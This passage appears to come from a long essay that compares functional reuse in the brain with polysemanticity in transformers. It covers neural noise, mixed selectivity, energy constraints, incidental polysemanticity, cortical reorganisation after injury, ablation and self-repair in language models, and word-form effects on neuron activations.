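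Measuring energy in spikes gives a similar result if noise grows with firing. Suppose a feature produces *N* spikes in total, from independent neurons with Fano factor *F*. The total has a variance of *FN*. Dividing the total by *N*, so that the feature's strength reads as 1, gives a variance of *F*/*N*, regardless of how many neurons the spikes come from.

The last row of the table describes a system without noise, such as a transformer in use. Spreading features across neurons can't reduce noise in such a system, so when there are enough neurons for every feature, random spreading only adds interference. The toy models of superposition shared dimensions because they had too few to give each feature its own.

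### When mixing makes a code more reliable

Nonlinear mixing can reduce errors without extra firing. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman compared codes for stimuli with *K* features, each with *n* possible values. In a code of order *O*, each neuron fires only for one combination of *O* feature values. A code of order 1 is pure, and a code of order *K* has one neuron for each possible stimulus.

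A stimulus that has one of two shapes and one of two colours can be represented by a pure code or a fully mixed code. The pure code has one neuron each for square, triangle, red and blue, so two neurons fire for any stimulus. The mixed code has one neuron for each combination, such as red square, so only one fires. If both codes have a total squared activity of 1, each active neuron in the pure code fires at 0.71, and changing only the colour moves the activity by a distance of 1. In the mixed code, the active neuron fires at 1, and any change of stimulus moves the activity by 1.41. In general, the smallest squared distance between the activity patterns for two stimuli, divided by the total squared activity, is 2*O*/*K*, where *K* is the number of features (here two, shape and colour) and *O* is the number of features each neuron combines.

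Noise causes a mistake when it pushes the activity closer to the pattern for another stimulus, so mistakes are rarer when the patterns are farther apart. If the noise in each neuron follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, an ideal reader makes a mistake about 4.5% of the time with the pure code and 0.7% with the mixed one. Johnston and his co-authors estimate a much larger gap for stimuli with five values per feature at a high signal-to-noise ratio, where pure codes make several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

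Mixed codes need more neurons, however. Six features with ten values each take 60 neurons in a pure code and a million in a fully mixed one. In an analysis that also counted the energy needed to maintain each neuron, mixed codes still kept stimuli further apart than pure codes did over a wide range of energy budgets, including rough estimates for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

The advantage of mixed codes also depends on which errors matter. In a fully mixed code, every stimulus is equally far from every other, so a decoder is as likely to mistake a 90° tilt for 180° as for 100°. Pure codes had a smaller average squared error when energy was scarce. Mixing also can't correct noise that affects the stimulus before the neurons encode it, and some such noise caused more errors in the more mixed codes.

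The researchers tested their explanation on recordings from monkeys' parietal cortex and found that cells mixed two unrelated features, even though the mixing enabled no useful linear readout. This is consistent with mixing generally improving reliability, but randomly wired networks also contain mixed cells that serve no purpose. Mixing can improve reliability only when there is noise, because without noise, distances of 1 and 1.41 both allow perfect readout.

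### When mixing makes stimuli harder to recover

Orhan and Ma reached a less favourable result in a 2015 analysis that Shi and colleagues review. They asked how accurately one can recover each of two stimuli from neurons that respond to a weighted average of both. In their numerical comparisons, this mixing reduced accuracy more than either a 50% drop in the strength of the neurons' responses or a twofold increase in their Fano factor.

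A simple example shows how averaging can do so much damage. Suppose one neuron's activation is *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B* and another's is (1 − *w*)*A* + *wB*, each with independent noise of variance 1. To recover *A*, the reader has to subtract the part due to *B*, and this gives a noise variance of

(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) / (2*w* − 1)²

With no mixing, *w* is 1 and the variance is 1. The variance rises to 1.9 when *w* is 0.8 and to 13 when *w* is 0.6. When *w* is 0.5, the neurons respond identically, so nobody can separate *A* from *B*.

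The loss arises because the weights are never negative, so the directions of *A* and *B* overlap whenever neurons mix them. Feature directions in a transformer can have negative entries. With the perpendicular directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples, a reader recovers both features with a noise variance of 1, the same as without mixing.

Orhan and Ma's result is compatible with the benefit Johnston and his co-authors found. In Johnston's reliable codes, cells respond to specific combinations of features and the reader identifies the whole stimulus, whereas Orhan and Ma's cells average the stimuli and the reader has to separate them. Orhan and Ma suggest that averaging may suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli rather than each stimulus separately. Their argument against mixing also depends on noise, because without it the reader in the example recovers *A*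 exactly for any *w* other than 0.5.

Noise can also push errors in one direction more than the other. Keemink and van Rossum (2017) modelled a population of neurons that encodes several stimuli at once. Estimates of the stimuli decoded from the population's activity could be biased and strongly correlated with one another, even though an idealised population encoding a single stimulus gives unbiased estimates. The bias vanishes without noise, but it shrinks only slowly as noise decreases, so estimates from moderately reliable neurons would still be biased.

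### Energy limits and neurons with a single use

A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove that under certain conditions these two facts favour neurons that respond to a single variable, even without noise.

Suppose two independent variables, *x* and *y*, each range evenly from −1 to 1. If one neuron follows *x* and another follows *y*, each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going below zero. If the neurons instead follow 0.8*x* − 0.6*y* and 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, each needs a baseline of 1.4, because each combination can fall to −1.4. The variance of each neuron's rate is 1/3 in both cases, but the average squared rate rises from 1/3 + 1² = 1.33 to 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29. Mixing therefore takes 72% more energy to represent the same information.

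The calculation with 100 neurons included only changes in activation and left out this baseline, which would put the spread code at a further disadvantage in real neurons.

The proof assumes that the variables are independent, with equal variances and ranges, and that firing depends on them linearly. A second theorem extends the result to a network that receives only mixtures of the variables and has to reconstruct them. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected this theorem because the published version omitted assumptions it needs to be true, including linearity.

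In simulations, small linear networks developed units that each represented a single variable only when the researchers required non-negative activity and penalised both activity and large weights. When any one of these three constraints was removed, units mixed variables again. Encouraging sparse activity alone did not prevent the mixing. In deeper networks with nonlinear input, early layers mixed the variables and later layers separated them.

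Whether variables are independent depends on the task. The researchers simulated an animal that had to track its own location and the positions of objects. When the objects' positions changed from one setting to another, the model developed some units for location and others for position relative to an object, much like two cell types in the rodent brain. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location units shifted their activity towards the objects.

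Whittington and colleagues argue that a brain should use separate neurons for categories it needs to read out. In contrast, the toy models of superposition often put features that never occur together on the same dimension. The results differ because the toy models had more features than dimensions, while the proof by Whittington and colleagues requires at least as many neurons as variables.

A transformer meets only some of the argument's conditions. Feedforward neurons in the original design never have negative activations, but many later models use functions that allow them, and entries of the residual stream can have either sign. Training often penalises large weights but usually not large activations. The argument therefore doesn't carry over, because transformers usually have no equivalent of an energy constraint and have too few neurons. This would be true even if transformers were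 noisy.

### Sharing that begins with random weights

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes how it arises in a small network that has to copy its input through a hidden layer. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the network has more hidden neurons than features.

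Training starts from random weights, so each feature has slightly stronger connections to some neurons than to others. The researchers added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. For a positive weight *w* between a feature and a neuron, ignoring the other features, each small step of training changes the weight in proportion to

(1 − *L*²)*w* − λ

Here *L* is the length of the vector of the feature's weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Learning increases large weights more than small ones, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. If 1 − *L*² is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.1 shrinks. As *L* approaches 1, a weight must be larger to keep growing, until only one neuron still represents the feature.

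The neuron that comes to represent a feature is usually the one with the strongest connection to it at the start of training, and two features can have the same one by chance. With *m* neurons, the probability of this is 1/*m* for any given pair of features. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can keep representing both, because one feature makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative, and the output layer can distinguish them. With *n* features, we should therefore expect about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons, and the experiments followed this trend.

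For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula predicts 2.5 shared neurons. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 2,500 neurons. Preventing this kind of sharing therefore takes many more neurons than preventing sharing due to scarcity.

The penalty helps cause polysemanticity even though it concentrates each feature in one neuron. Without it, every neuron in this network would respond a little to every feature. The hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so we could rotate its activations freely and single neurons would have no special status. The penalty gives them that status, and the random initialization then determines which features share a neuron.

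*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) supports both parts of this account. In its experiments, too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and too strong a penalty harmed performance. Starting the neurons with negative biases and no penalty made them about as specialised as the best penalty did, with lower error, so initialisation alone can change how polysemantic neurons become.

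Lecomte and colleagues also name neural noise as a possible cause. In a layer that we can rotate freely, noise could take the place of the penalty only if rotation changes the noise's distribution, as it does when individual neurons switch off at random. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't favour single neurons.

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the features in it never occur together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they often did. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed the prediction was worth testing. They also noted that developers seldom use this penalty on activations, so large models would need some other process to concentrate features in single neurons. The result shows that polysemanticity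 does not require scarcity, but not how common the incidental kind is in transformers.

### Dropout and low-precision arithmetic

Engineers sometimes add noise to a transformer. With dropout, they set each activation to zero with probability *p* during training and divide the rest by 1 − *p* to keep the average the same. An activation of *a* then has variance *a*²*p*/(1 − *p*), or 0.11*a*² if *p* is 0.1.

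Dropout noise grows in proportion to the activation, so weaker activations don't make it relatively larger. In the example with 100 neurons, a feature active alone would have a noise variance of 0.011 in the dedicated code and 0.0011 in the spread one, even at equal energy. Dropout can therefore favour spreading where constant noise does not. But one other active feature raises the noise in the spread code to 0.0022 and adds interference of 0.01. The total of about 0.012 is slightly worse than the dedicated code's 0.011, so spreading would help more if training also made the features' directions perpendicular.

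Dropout could thus leave a trained model with features spread over more neurons than necessary. However, engineers turn it off once training ends, and they have trained many large language models without it. Shi and colleagues list redundancy from training noise, superposition, and directions that are merely tilted relative to the neurons as competing explanations of polysemantic neurons. They report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

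Engineers often store weights and activations at low precision to save memory and time. Ordinary rounding always produces the same error for the same number, so it resembles interference more than noise. The errors can also be very small. Rounding to the nearest hundredth typically gives an error variance of about 0.000008, less than a thousandth of the 0.01 from one interfering feature in the example.

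Rounding also limits how many states a layer can distinguish. Shi and colleagues put the maximum at (1 + 2*R*/δ)ᵐ for *m* activations that each lie between −*R* and *R*, where δ is the smallest step a reader can distinguish. For example, two activations between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.5, allow 25 states. Superposition can't raise this limit, however the features are arranged.

### Explanations that need noise

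The greater reliability of nonlinear mixed codes and the benefit of repeating a signal across many neurons both depend on noise, so neither explains why a transformer in use would have polysemantic neurons. Orhan and Ma's reason for keeping stimuli apart and the bias that Keemink and van Rossum found also depend on noise, so they don't explain it either. The exclusive-or argument for nonlinear mixing still applies, as does the account of incidental polysemanticity, which came from work on artificial networks.

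The reliability argument could perhaps be adapted to interference instead of noise. Averaging over neurons helps when errors differ from one neuron to the next, and interference can differ in this way even though it repeats exactly for the same input. Greater distances between activity patterns would also protect against a fixed error. But training can reduce interference by changing the features' directions, and it can't reduce random noise this way. Johnston and his co-authors also assumed that noise is independent of the stimulus when they calculated error rates, whereas interference depends on which features are active. To test the adapted argument, researchers would need to vary the interference in a network and see whether nonlinear mixing increases with it.

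The absence of noise does not block any of Anderson's five claims, because he did not use noise to support them.

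## Plasticity, evolution and the order in which uses are acquired

A part of the brain can gain a use over millions of years of evolution, over a childhood or within weeks of practice. Only some of these processes have a counterpart in a transformer. This difference matters most for the claim that older parts have more uses, but it also affects what researchers can infer when they damage a part and see what stops working.

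### How brains and transformers gain new uses

Anderson's theory concerns reuse over evolution, while Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling concerns learning within one lifetime. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it. Dehaene proposes that learning to read repurposes a piece of cortex that already recognised objects and was suited to small, detailed shapes. In Anderson's theory a circuit may gain a use with little internal change, whereas recycling alters the circuit itself.

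Responses can also change within minutes. De Wit and Matheson describe an experiment in which people watched videos in a scanner while looking for either vehicles or humans. Almost every region of the cortex shifted its responses towards whatever the person was looking for.

A transformer usually acquires most of its abilities in one long training run on mixed text, so it learns grammar, arithmetic and French over the same period. Developers may then train it further, for example to follow instructions. When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still adapt to a prompt. If the prompt defines an invented word, the model can use that word correctly later in the text, because attention heads carry information from the definition to later positions. The definition affects only the activations, so the model doesn't retain it for new conversations.

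| | Brain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Across generations | Natural selection reuses inherited circuits | Engineers reuse designs but usually start from random weights |
| During learning | Experience changes connections | Training changes weights |
| From moment to moment | Attention and context change responses | The prompt changes activations |
| After damage | Immediate changes, then weeks or months of relearning | Immediate changes only, unless engineers resume training |

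Adapting to a prompt resembles Anderson's kind of reuse in one respect, because existing components serve a new purpose without changing internally. Further training is closer to recycling, since it can alter the components and weaken their earlier uses.

### Position in the cortex as a measure of age

Anderson tested the age claim using each area's position in place of its age, because there is little agreement about how old each area is. He treated areas at the back as older, and his position coordinate increases towards the front, so the claim predicts a negative correlation. He found a correlation of −0.412 between position and the number of tasks that activated an area. In the data behind his figure of nine domains per region, the correlation between position and the number of domains was −0.312.

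The squared correlations show that a straight-line relationship accounts for 17% of the variation for tasks and 10% for domains. Anderson concedes that these shares are "not especially high", but finds the direction striking. Traditional theories would predict the opposite, because they hold that the old visual areas at the back are the most specialised.

Position could predict the number of uses for reasons other than age. Many experiments show people words or pictures. If the control task holds their attention less than the main task, subtracting its activity leaves some visual activity behind, and areas at the back of the brain then appear to take part in many domains. Neighbouring regions also probably have similar counts, so the 66 regions provide less evidence than 66 independent observations would. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent observations, a correlation would have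 to be stronger than about −0.44 to pass the usual test of significance, and neither of Anderson's was. The claim about age therefore has weak support even in brains.

### Early and late components in training

Engineers may copy the number of layers and heads from an earlier model, but they usually start the new model with random weights, so no head inherits a function. Sometimes, though, they add layers to a trained model and train it on a new task. The original layers are then older than the added ones and had uses before the new task, so Anderson's reasoning could apply to them.

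Within a single training run, the closest equivalent to a component's age is the time since it settled into a function. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", for example, such a head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. These heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. In a large trained model, some induction heads also matched text less literally, for example by matching a word to its translation.

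This could be a case of early components gaining further uses, but it doesn't establish that they gained them because they were early. If a pattern is common in text, a model has more chances to learn it early and more contexts in which to use it. Early components could have more uses for that reason alone.

A function can also be older than the attention head that currently performs it, so it can be unclear which of the two ages to count. In 2024, Curt Tigges and co-workers followed circuits through the training of language models of several sizes. Components with a given function appeared after similar amounts of text across model sizes, but the function could move from one head to another during training while the overall method of solving the task stayed the same.

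A fair test of the age claim would use two models trained on the same texts in different orders, so that one learns an ability early and the other learns it late. If age matters, the components behind that ability should have more uses in the model that learned it early. Training order would then be a real counterpart to evolutionary age.

### Whether the cortex reorganises after an injury

Michael Merzenich and co-workers amputated a monkey's finger and found that the neighbouring fingers had taken over its part of the touch cortex. Such takeovers seemed limited to about 2 mm. Then Pons and co-workers studied monkeys that had lost all sensation from an arm. They reported that input from the face had taken over the arm's entire area of cortex, which was 10 to 14 mm across, as *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts.

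Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that a piece of cortex can't change its job this easily. If it can, it is hard to maintain that it has a stable working. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it did not perform before, and thereby affects behaviour. In their view, none of the famous cases meets all three conditions.

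Part of their argument concerns how researchers draw the maps. A winner-takes-all map assigns each spot to the body part that produces the strongest response there. If a spot responds at 10 Hz to the index finger, 4 Hz to the middle finger and 3 Hz to the thumb, the map assigns it to the index finger. If the animal then loses that finger, the spot may still respond at 4 Hz to the middle finger, but the map now assigns it to the middle finger.

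Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which researchers scanned people before and after blocking the nerves of the index finger. After the block, the neighbouring fingers appeared to have taken over the index finger's area of cortex. But the researchers got a statistically identical map from the scans taken before the block when they left the index finger out of the comparison.

Makin and Krakauer think that some remapping is real. After surgeons cut a nerve in a monkey's hand, most of the change in the map appeared immediately, and responses became more precise over the following months. The immediate change suggests that the connections already existed and that losing the main input exposed their effects.

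In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards, for up to five years. This let them compare each person's brain activity before and after surgery instead of relying on comparisons between amputees and other people. After surgery, the participants tried to move their missing fingers, which they could still feel. At six months, the activity pattern for each finger correlated with its pattern before surgery at between 0.68 and 0.91, within the range for people who had not had surgery. Activity from moving the lips did not spread into the hand area.

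The researchers also trained a program to recognise fingers from scans taken either before or after surgery, then tested it on scans from the other period. At the last session, accuracy was about 90% in one person after 18 months, 67% in another after five years and 89% in the third after six months. The person with the lowest score already had poor control of the hand before surgery.

Ben Godde, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, raised objections in Askham (2025), *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*. The participants' limbs were already injured, so they may have lost some sensation before the first scan. Their attempts to move also sent signals to the touch cortex from elsewhere in the brain, so a map based on touch alone might have changed without being detected. Makin, who led the research, replied that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors.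 That answers the objection for the lips but not for the missing hand, which can't be touched. Godde also counts the exposure of existing connections as reorganisation, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

Maps do change after some injuries. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, compared 21 people with surgically repaired hand nerves and 30 people without such injuries. On average, the fingers' activity patterns were as distinct in the patients as in the others, but the similarities between particular fingers' patterns differed. A cut nerve's fibres regrow without guidance and can reach the wrong finger, so the map may have changed because the cortex received rerouted signals, while its own circuits stayed largely the same. Weber and colleagues found no reliable link between the altered maps and patients'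 difficulty in locating a touch.

The older account still has supporters. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* reports enlarged movement maps for the remaining part of the limb in two people with phantom limb pain. It describes this finding as more consistent with harmful reorganisation, but also states that its design can't decide between the two accounts.

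### Familiar operations on unfamiliar inputs

If an area's inputs can change while its circuits stay the same, it may be put to different uses but still work in the same way. Some of the best evidence for this comes from animals that lost a sense early in life. In three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally helps to locate sounds. The cats then almost completely failed to locate visual targets on the opposite side. In hearing cats, cooling the same area affected their ability to locate sounds but not visual targets. The area may therefore help both groups locate things, using different senses.

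But when the researchers cooled a visual area instead, both deaf and hearing cats failed the visual task, so the other area had not replaced the visual system. Makin and Krakauer also cite a region that responds to pictures of body parts in sighted people, and to hand shapes explored by touch in people born blind.

They interpret the experiment on rewired ferrets similarly. Redirecting signals from the eye gave the auditory cortex a map of visual orientations, which Toskos Dils and Flusberg used as evidence against a fixed working. The animals also could not respond correctly to light without that cortex. But the behavioural test required them only to detect light and distinguish it from sound, not to judge orientation. Auditory cortex may detect signals anyway, so the experiment did not show that the animals used the new map.

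de Wit and Matheson cite less favourable evidence. In people blind from birth, visual cortex responds to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations, and it is hard to name one operation that would suit those tasks as well as vision. Makin and Krakauer answer that such complex tasks leave many alternative explanations open. They also point out that magnetic stimulation, which researchers use to test whether an area is needed, affects tissue beyond its target.

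Even if Makin and Krakauer are right, their reason for expecting a cortical area to keep the same operation does not apply to transformers. They attribute this stability to differences in cells and connections that genes establish largely before experience. Within a transformer layer, the heads share one design and start from random weights, so no designed difference keeps their operations distinct. The same is true of the feedforward neurons. This is another relevant difference under Bartha's test, though a component may still settle into one operation during training.

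### Compensation without learning

Researchers test a transformer's components by ablation, which means removing a component or fixing its activation to see how the output changes. The effect is often smaller than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated on the same input, with no change in the model's weights.

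The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation because it trains a model to work with randomly missing activations.

One cause is that late feedforward layers tend to lower the score of whichever token currently scores highest. Suppose an attention head raises the correct token's score by 2, and a later layer lowers it by half that amount, leaving a net gain of 1. If we remove the head, the later layer no longer makes that reduction, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. This looks like repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

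Self-repair can be measured as the change in the final score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. In the example, this is −1 − (−2) = 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this kind of measure to attention heads in the roughly billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of text. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its output on other text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

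Even heads in the last layer showed it, although no attention or feedforward layer comes after them. Rescaling can explain this, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing its predictions, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Suppose the stream is (4, 3) and a head supplies 3 of the 4 units in the first entry. Dividing by the length, which is 5, gives a first entry of 0.80. Without the head, the stream is (1, 3) and its length is about 3.16, so the first entry becomes 0.32. The head had contributed 0.60 to the rescaled value, but removing it lowers that value by only 0.48.

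*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that exists before the ablation. It examines the circuit that completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John, in which some heads raise the score of the right name and others lower it. Seven of the heads that could be tested followed the predicted pattern, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, damage leaves a counterweight with less to oppose but does not give it a new role.

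Some models also contain real backups. Researchers had already identified eight backup heads for this kind of task among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main heads that supply the name. Leaving out those three, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen head of another kind 60% of the time in the intact model, where guessing would give 50%, and 94% of the time once the main heads were gone.

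These results resemble the immediate changes in the touch cortex, because in both an apparent takeover can come from connections or influences that were present before the damage. But a brain can later learn new ways of performing a task, which a transformer with fixed weights cannot do. Removing parts of a model and then resuming training, as Zhang did with image classifiers, is a closer counterpart to long-term recovery.

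### From damage to function

Recovery complicates inferences from brain injuries because a patient's later abilities reflect both the damage and the adjustment to it. The cause of recovery is also hard to identify. After squirrel monkeys had small strokes in the hand area of their motor cortex, nearby areas appeared to take over control of the hand, but this expansion was not necessary for recovery. With intensive training, the monkeys regained their dexterity in three to four weeks, and stimulating nearby areas now moved the fingers and wrist, where before it had moved the elbow and shoulder. But Makin and Krakauer point out that other monkeys recovered without training in about two months, even though the area controlling the fingers shrank around the stroke.

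de Wit and Matheson add that if an undamaged area really gave up its old job to replace a damaged one, patients should lose one ability as they regain another. They know of few reports of such losses. Some stroke patients have even improved at language after therapy for arm movement, as one might expect if language and movement share circuits. General improvements in health or motivation could also contribute, so this is suggestive at best.

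Damage can also make a brain look more modular than it is. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A but keeps B, while another loses B but keeps A. Psychologists have often taken this pattern as evidence for separate modules, but it does not rule out reuse. Anderson argues that damage to a system without modules can also cause a specific deficit, and that patients known for one striking deficit often have several others.

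In a transformer, researchers can rule out relearning, but they still can't equate the effect of an ablation with the component's normal function. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one may change nothing, but the model fails at the task when both are removed. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would require 10,296 combinations, so it helps to begin with heads already known to matter.

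A large ablation effect can also be misleading. Setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value they rarely receive, so some of the effect may come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of information. Replacing the activation with its average is often less extreme, but it can still produce combinations of activations that do not occur naturally. To count a component's uses, researchers therefore need to compare several kinds of ablation and test for backups in each task.

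### Neurons that change roles

A neuron's role can also change without injury. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and co-workers followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many cells gained, lost or changed their responses to parts of the task, while the mice kept performing it well. Neuroscientists call these changes representational drift.

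Carl Schoonover and co-workers found something similar in the olfactory cortex of mice in 2021. They trained a program to identify smells from neural activity recorded on the first day. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on recordings made 32 days later, although the neurons still carried enough information to distinguish the smells. Regular exposure to a smell slowed the drift. Part of the apparent drift in such experiments may come from subtle changes in behaviour or from researchers mistaking one cell for its neighbour.

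A voxel's average in a scan can stay the same when two of its neurons exchange roles. The finger maps of the three amputees could therefore have stayed stable for years even if individual neurons drifted in what they responded to.

Drift can also inflate counts of uses. If a neuron responds to a sound in March and to a reward in May, an experimenter who pools the recordings will count two uses, though the neuron may have had only one at a time. The neuron would then have changed its use rather than shared itself between two, and the uses would never have competed for it. The monkey experiments that counted neurons shared between categories avoided this problem by mixing the trials within a session.

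The weights of a frozen transformer do not drift, so researchers can repeat an ablation exactly on the same component months later. If they get a different result, they can look for the cause in the inputs, the software or the method. But further training can move a function between heads, so a map of what each head does in one version may be wrong for the next, even if both perform the task equally well.

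## Full access to a transformer and the questions it leaves open

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs and read the strength of every connection. They have fewer distinct neurons to study, because networks use copies of the same ones. They can also construct inputs that activate a chosen neuron, intervene exactly on any part, and share identical copies of the network, so colleagues can repeat an experiment on exactly the same component. If a problem from neuroscience reappears in a system with these advantages, poor instruments can't be the whole explanation.

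### Which advantages transformers have

Most of Olah's examples came from networks that process images, and not all of the advantages carry over to language models, but complete recording does. Anyone who has a transformer's weights can run millions of texts through it and store every activation, without the noise and cell fatigue of brain recordings. They can also read the strength of every connection. Olah points out that even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits.

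Transformers have many more distinct neurons than the early layers of an image network, which makes it harder to study them one by one. An image network applies the same detector at every place in a picture, so one description covers all the copies. Olah estimated that the early layers of the image network InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study individually, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. A transformer also reuses its neurons, at every token position, but GPT-2 small still has 36,864 feedforward neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models has about 2.3 million.

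Constructing an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron is also harder with text than with images. In an image network, researchers can start from random pixels and adjust them gradually until the neuron responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron detects more than an ear or an eye. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, because no token lies halfway between "dog" and "cat". Researchers can instead adjust the vectors that represent tokens, but the result may not correspond to any real text. They therefore rely heavily on existing texts that activate the neuron, which show what its response correlates with but not what causes it.

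Researchers can also intervene exactly on transformers, although the results can be hard to interpret if the intervention produces unusual activations or backup components compensate for it. They can all study the same model only if its developer allows it. Anyone can check that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and can run similar checks on language models with published weights, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. But the developers of many of the strongest models keep the weights private. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on the residual stream of Claude, for example, unless the company gives them access.

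### What perfect measurement rules out

One part may seem to do several jobs because the instrument merged several parts, as a scanner does when it averages over a voxel, because the analysis counted one job as several, or because the part really does several jobs. Perfect measurement rules out only the first explanation, so if a difficulty persists under perfect measurement, poor measurement can't be the only cause.

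*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) draws a similar lesson for neuroscience. When recordings from a brain are puzzling, neuroscientists can blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state. Researchers who study artificial networks can't blame either, yet they still struggle to find satisfying explanations. Lindsay concludes that recording technology was never the only obstacle and that the methods of analysis may also be inadequate.

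This inference shows that a network can have shared parts without any measurement error, so neuroscientists can't assume that better recordings will make sharing disappear. The scanner could still be responsible for apparent sharing in a brain region. Exact records of a transformer are also limited to the inputs that someone chose to test.

Even when every activation is measured exactly, a single feedforward neuron can be polysemantic, responding strongly to both chess notation and bread recipes. But calling it polysemantic requires the analyst to judge that these are two unrelated things rather than two examples of one thing.

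### Two meanings of the same word

A neuron may respond to "bank" in sentences about money and sentences about rivers. Standard measures count this as two concepts sharing a neuron through superposition. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested the simpler explanation that such neurons respond to the word itself.

The experiment used 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings, chosen from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled word meanings. It compared feedforward activations at the chosen word's position across four kinds of sentence pair, in nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

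| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) in both sentences | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and a synonym | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, activations were more alike for two meanings of one word than for synonyms, which is the reverse of what we would expect if neurons mainly tracked meaning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the largest Llama 2 model, it averaged 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

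Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the effect of word form with a ratio:

*R* = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

The share of the overlap that comes from the word differs from this ratio, *R*, but can be calculated from it. Suppose that sharing a word adds *a* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *b*. Then *R* is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), and the word's share, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is (1 + *R*)/2. The largest model had an *R* of 0.45, so a little under three quarters of the overlap came from the word and the rest from the meaning. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two effects add. The researchers report an interaction below 0.04 in every model, but an interaction close to that limit would be almost as large as the whole difference between 0.117 and 0.076, which is 0.041.

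The test may also understate the effect of meaning. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym, and synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

We should expect some of this overlap, because a transformer starts with the same token vector for both meanings of "bank" and separates them as attention heads bring in information from the context. In GPT-2, *R* was 0.71 for the token vectors before any layer had processed them, 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last.

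Standard scores flag some neurons as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form. Word form explains most of the overlap on this test, but the test used only ambiguous words, so 57% is not an estimate for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for word form, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 lost the label, compared with an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covered only about 50 neurons for each word.

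Ablation gives some further support. Removing GPT-2 neurons selective for one meaning of a word mainly harmed predictions in sentences using that meaning. Removing neurons that respond equally to both meanings had little effect on either, so those neurons would not meet the causal standard that Barez and colleagues set for polysemanticity. But the effects were small. Removing neurons selective for the first meaning raised perplexity (higher means worse prediction) by 0.55, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64.

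Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem. In two models, 18 to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to its two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these as features for word forms, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a feature that marks plural nouns would also respond equally to both meanings of "banks". Their main example is a feature that responds to 232 ambiguous words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is very unlikely to detect one particular word.

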